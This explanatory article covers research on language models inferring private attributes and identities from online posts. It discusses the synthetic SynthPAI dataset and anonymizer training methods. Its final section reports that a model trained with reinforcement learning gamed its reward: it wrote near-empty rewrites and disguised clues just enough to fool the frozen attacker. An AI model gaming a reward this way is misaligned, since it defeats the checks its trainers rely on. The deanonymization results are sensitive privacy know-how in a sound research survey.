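But a published text stays the same while attackers improve. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026), who also worked on AURA, created 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. They then tested whether attackers could name those people. The five best attackers named 47% to 48% of them. Even without web search, three open models named 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training.

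Wen and Li then masked names and other entities in 143 of the interviews in which at least one attacker had identified the person. At least one attacker still succeeded in 85.3% of them. Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the researchers had already removed direct identifiers. On the masked texts, GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025, identified 26.6% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 79.0% at its highest reasoning setting. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the pace of progress, because the older model was small even for its time. Wen and Li did not test adversarial anonymization, so it is unknown whether its protection would weaken as fast.

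The attackers also rated their confidence, and six of the stronger agents were right 89% to 97% of the time when they expressed high confidence in a name. An attacker working through thousands of texts could therefore discard the doubtful guesses and act only on the rest. This gives some support to Staab and colleagues' emphasis on certainty, since a rewrite that leaves the attacker unsure gives it less to act on. But a different or later attacker may be more certain about the same text. Writers can rerun a better anonymizer on their own drafts, but not on copies that other people have already saved, such as those in the public archive that PersonalReddit's comments came from.

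## What is SynthPAI, and can invented posts stand in for real ones?

Researchers who study personal attribute inference need texts paired with private facts about the writers, but they can't publish such data. If the ETH group released PersonalReddit, anyone could probably find many of the accounts by searching for the text of a comment. Staab and colleagues have therefore kept the dataset within their own team, so other researchers can't check the main results.

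SynthPAI is the group's substitute for real posts, a public set of 7,823 invented comments by 300 invented people. One alternative, the PAN contest data, usually covers only sex and age, and researchers often have to rebuild it through Twitter's API. The ETH group had also released 525 synthetic examples in 2023, but these came from one-on-one conversations and did not read much like forum posts. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how well people can spot such inferences, describes SynthPAI as the only public dataset for the task. This is slightly exaggerated, since PANDORA, a set of real Reddit histories, also has some demographic labels.

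### How GPT-4 wrote the threads

Yukhymenko and colleagues had GPT-4 do all the writing. They showed it a few handwritten profiles and asked for 50 more at a time, each with all eight attributes, then checked the final 300 by hand. GPT-4 also wrote a description of how each person would post on Reddit. One example is a 35-year-old American software engineer in Zurich who uses correct grammar and occasional programming jargon.

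GPT-4 then played these people in 103 threads. Each thread began with a post meant to draw out one attribute, modelled on real posts from a suitable subreddit. Each agent (a copy of GPT-4 with one person's profile) judged whether the post would interest that person. The interested agents took turns over several rounds, either replying to a comment or staying silent. A scoring formula made replies more likely near the top of a thread and in branches where the agent had already posted.

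Before posting a reply, the agent summarized the discussion and its own earlier comments, then checked its draft against the writing style. The researchers prompted it to reflect its profile strongly without directly stating facts such as its city. They also told agents to be critical 70% of the time, because language models tend to agree with everyone.

### From 4,748 tags to 1,110 labels

GPT-4 tagged each comment with the attributes a reader could infer from it, producing 4,748 tags. A human labeller reviewed every comment, rejected 676 tags and added 658 that GPT-4 had missed, which left 4,730. The labeller also rated how hard each inference was on the 2023 experiment's scale, from 1 (stated plainly) to 5 (hardest).

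The researchers next combined each person's labels. If several comments revealed the same fact, the combined label took the rating of the easiest one. They then kept only the labels that matched the person's profile, which left 1,110 of a possible 2,400 facts (300 people with eight attributes each).

The last step removes mistakes, but it also limits the dataset to facts that a human reader got right. A model that detects subtler clues than the labeller did scores no higher for it.

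Yukhymenko and colleagues report a false-positive rate of just 1% for GPT-4's tags, and conclude that the process can produce high-quality labels without human help. The rate is low mainly because it counts every case in which the labeller found nothing to infer:

false-positive rate = 676 ÷ (676 + 57,170) ≈ 1%

Someone using the tags would want to know how many of them are wrong:

share of tags rejected = 676 ÷ 4,748 ≈ 14%

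The labeller rejected about one in seven of GPT-4's tags. The true error rate could be higher, because the labeller was correcting existing tags instead of assigning new ones and may have accepted some doubtful ones. Extending SynthPAI automatically would probably produce errors at a similar rate.

### Could people tell the comments were invented?

The researchers recruited 40 native English speakers through Clickworker and showed each of them 50 comments, one at a time. Half of the 1,000 comments came from SynthPAI and half from the subreddit AskReddit. Each comment had at least five words and was judged by two people, giving 2,000 judgments.

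| Source of the comment | Judged human | Judged AI-generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SynthPAI | 792 (79%) | 208 (21%) |
| Reddit | 830 (83%) | 170 (17%) |

Participants correctly judged whether a comment was real or invented 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. They answered "human" for most comments of both kinds, so the accuracy figure partly reflects a reluctance to call anything fake. But they called invented comments fake only slightly more often than real ones. Language models did little better. GPT-4 was right 53.3% of the time, although the same version had written the invented comments, and Llama 3 70B was right 53.4%.

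This is good evidence that single comments pass as real, but half of all SynthPAI comments are 69 characters or shorter, which gives a reader little to judge by. Participants also never saw a whole thread or everything one person had written, where repetition is much easier to notice. In a thread about gender roles at work that the researchers published as an example, at least ten comments use some version of the phrase "isn't immune" about academia, law, hospitality and other fields, though each comment would look normal on its own.

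### Do models do as well as on real comments?

For attribute inference, getting the same results as experiments on real text matters more than whether the comments fool people. Yukhymenko and colleagues repeated the 2023 attack on SynthPAI with 18 language models. GPT-4 was again the most accurate, at 76%, closely followed by Claude 3 Opus, and larger models again beat smaller ones from the same family. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower than on PersonalReddit, but the drop was similar across models, so their ranking stayed much the same.

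| Attribute | SynthPAI labels | Rated 4 or 5 for difficulty | GPT-4 on PersonalReddit | GPT-4 on SynthPAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 141 | 7 | 97.8% | 92.8% |
| Place of birth | 36 | 12 | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Relationship status | 129 | 0 | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| Location | 127 | 73 | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Age | 148 | 7 | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| Occupation | 232 | 0 | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Education | 139 | 1 | 67.8% | 73.0% |
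| Income | 158 | 2 | 62.5% | 66.7% |

The researchers attribute the drop to real people sometimes stating their age or home town outright, which the agents were told to avoid. No age label in SynthPAI has a difficulty rating of 1. The mix of attributes also matters, because sex, the easiest attribute to guess, makes up 26% of the labels in PersonalReddit and only 13% in SynthPAI. With PersonalReddit's mix, GPT-4 would have scored about 81% on SynthPAI, so the mix accounts for roughly half the gap. GPT-4 guessed occupation, education and income more accurately from the invented comments than from the real ones.

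Masking also failed on the invented posts in much the same way as on real ones. After Azure removed every place name it could find, GPT-4 still got about half of the locations right, compared with about 55% on the real comments. One invented gym trainer in Rio de Janeiro writes about street workouts and "block parties with samba beats". Azure masked "parties" but left "samba beats", and GPT-4's first guess was still Rio.

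When Staab and colleagues reran their anonymizer tests on SynthPAI, GPT-4 again gave the best balance of privacy and utility, with Llama 3.1 70B close behind. On the 525 older examples, however, Llama models sometimes beat GPT-4, possibly because lighter editing works better on those simpler texts. Invented text doesn't always give the same results as real text, so the agreement between SynthPAI and PersonalReddit is some evidence that SynthPAI can stand in for real posts.

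### Where the invented posts fall short

GPT-4 wrote the comments, tagged them and then attacked them. When it writes as a trainer from Rio, it probably chooses clues it associates with Rio, and it will recognize the same clues later. This could make its attacks look more accurate than they would be on real people, who also leave clues that a model wouldn't invent. It is somewhat reassuring that GPT-4 did worse on SynthPAI than on real comments, and that Claude, which another company built, did well. But different models may have absorbed the same stereotypes. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) cites several studies in which populations written entirely by language models repeated stereotypes and varied less than real ones.

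"Varied" describes the 300 profiles more accurately than "representative", the word Yukhymenko and colleagues use. At least 19 of the people are professors and seven are current or former museum curators. Relationship statuses are spread almost evenly, so widowed people are far too common for a group with a median age of 38. Nobody is under 18 or left education before finishing high school.

The lack of real population statistics limits what SynthPAI can measure. An attacker's success depends partly on base rates, and SynthPAI's differ from those on any real forum. The dataset also cannot show how many real people share a given combination of facts, which determines whether someone is identifiable. Krčo and colleagues could estimate that number in RAT-Bench because they took their profiles from census records.

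Hard cases are also scarce. Only 102 of the 1,110 labels are rated 4 or 5, and 85 of those concern a location or place of birth. The proportion is about the same as in the 2023 masking test on real comments, so this isn't unrealistic, but it leaves too few examples to test difficult inferences about occupation or relationships. The *Beyond PII* researchers tried to pick texts at every level of difficulty for each attribute and found that some levels were missing.

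All the comments are in English, although the invented people live in 163 cities. The prompts also told agents of every age to check that they were writing "like a 15 year old", which may have removed some of the differences in style that reveal a person's age.

Finally, the comment histories are short. SynthPAI users averaged 26 comments, and one experiment in *AccretionLink* (2026) left out 39 of the 300 users because they had fewer than eight distinct comments. The real PANDORA users in *GraphProfiler* (2026) averaged about 450 (93,591 comments from 208 people). PersonalReddit, the dataset SynthPAI replaces, has even fewer, at about 11 per profile. The histories in both SynthPAI and PersonalReddit are too short to test what an attacker could learn by combining hundreds of posts.

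### Training anonymizers that run at home

One of the main uses of SynthPAI has been training small models to anonymize text. These models can run on the writer's own computer, which keeps the text private, but they usually anonymize less well than large ones. Researchers can improve them with examples from a stronger model, and with SynthPAI they can generate those examples without sending any real person's comments to a company.

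Staab and colleagues first tried this in a small experiment in their 2024 paper. They trained a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, small enough in principle to run on a phone, on inferences that the much larger Llama 3.1 70B had made from SynthPAI and the older synthetic examples. They trained this small model only as the attacker and used an untrained copy to rewrite the text. On the real comments in PersonalReddit, the pair's results were much closer to the 70B model's than to the untrained 8B model's. Results were worse when they also trained the rewriter, because it became too cautious and never exceeded the level of privacy that the 70B model reached in one round.

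In *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) introduced SEAL, a method for training one small model to handle every step of adversarial anonymization. They first ran adversarial anonymization on SynthPAI comments with GPT-4o, saving every version of each text along with the attacker's guesses and the utility scores. They then used these records to train Llama 3 8B to infer attributes, judge utility and rewrite text. The rewriting examples were pairs in which the later version was more private and at least as useful. In a second stage, they trained the model to prefer the better of two rewrites of the same text. The finished model checks and revises its own rewrites without help from another model.

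They trained SEAL on 275 of the invented people and tested it on comments by the other 25. The attacker inferred 62.5% of the attributes from the original comments, 43.4% after one round with GPT-4o and 39.1% after one round with SEAL. Three rounds with SEAL reduced this to 26.3%, at an estimated 1% of GPT-4o's running cost. The researchers also wrote 500 harder texts in which the clues lie in the overall story rather than in particular words. On these, GPT-4o did better after one round (56.8% against 60.9%), and SEAL needed a second round to get below 56.8%. The attacker may not have been very strong, since it is listed as GPT-4 in the paper's main text but as the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini in the appendix.

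As SEAL made the text more private, its score for preserving meaning fell from 0.83 after one round to 0.67 after three. In one example, a writer in Tokyo remarks that "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here". After five rounds, SEAL had turned this into "things can sometimes be found in unexpected places", which protects the writer's privacy but loses the point of the remark.

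Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, argue that this kind of damage happens because the anonymizer doesn't stop when it should. A small attacker model often flags weak or imaginary clues, and the anonymizer deletes harmless text in response. Their method, RLAA, needs no training data. It adds a third step in which the same small model rates each of the attacker's inferences as high, medium, low or invalid. The anonymizer acts only on the inferences that pass, and the process stops when none do.

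They tested RLAA on the 525 older synthetic conversations (which they confusingly call PersonalReddit) and on 885 real Reddit posts in which people disclosed health conditions. All the methods in the table ran on Llama 3 8B, and a much larger DeepSeek model acted as the attacker and scored utility.

| Method | Attacker accuracy, synthetic | Utility, synthetic | Attacker accuracy, real | Utility, real |
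| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | 44.4% | 1.00 | 49.4% | 1.00 |
| Adversarial anonymization, untrained | 19.5% | 0.73 | 15.9% | 0.82 |
| SEAL | 17.9% | 0.46 | 2.3% | 0.63 |
| RLAA | 21.3% | 0.88 | 11.4% | 0.86 |

On the synthetic conversations, RLAA protected privacy slightly less than the untrained loop but produced much better text. On the real posts, it did better on both measures. Five annotators each compared 50 pairs of rewrites and preferred RLAA's version to the untrained loop's 88% of the time.

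SEAL hid the most but badly damaged the text. Duan and colleagues attribute this to its training examples, which demonstrated how to keep editing but not when to stop. It probably also mattered that SEAL was trained on SynthPAI's very short comments and then tested on longer texts of a different kind. The ETH experiment worked better on real comments, but only its attacker was trained on invented data. Rewriting was the harder part to teach in both cases, although the ETH group's trained rewriter changed too little and SEAL changed too much.

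*GRASP* uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite comments. It starts from SEAL's SynthPAI training data. The model writes several versions of the same comment, a frozen copy of the model scores each one for privacy and utility, and training favors the versions that score above the group's average.

The model learned to exploit flaws in the reward. It could earn a high privacy score by writing almost nothing, so the researchers required each rewrite to have between half and twice as many words as the original. When the reward penalized only correct guesses, the model learned to disguise a clue just enough to mislead the frozen attacker, but a stronger attacker could still work it out. The researchers therefore penalized every confident guess, right or wrong, which pushed the model to remove the clue instead. They also set a minimum utility score so that rewrites would keep enough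 of the original meaning.

With these rules in place, GRASP balanced privacy and utility better than SEAL according to three AI judges, again at about 1% of GPT-4o's cost. But the researchers tested it on the same two sets of invented texts as SEAL, so it's unclear whether the minimum utility score would prevent the damage that SEAL did to real posts.
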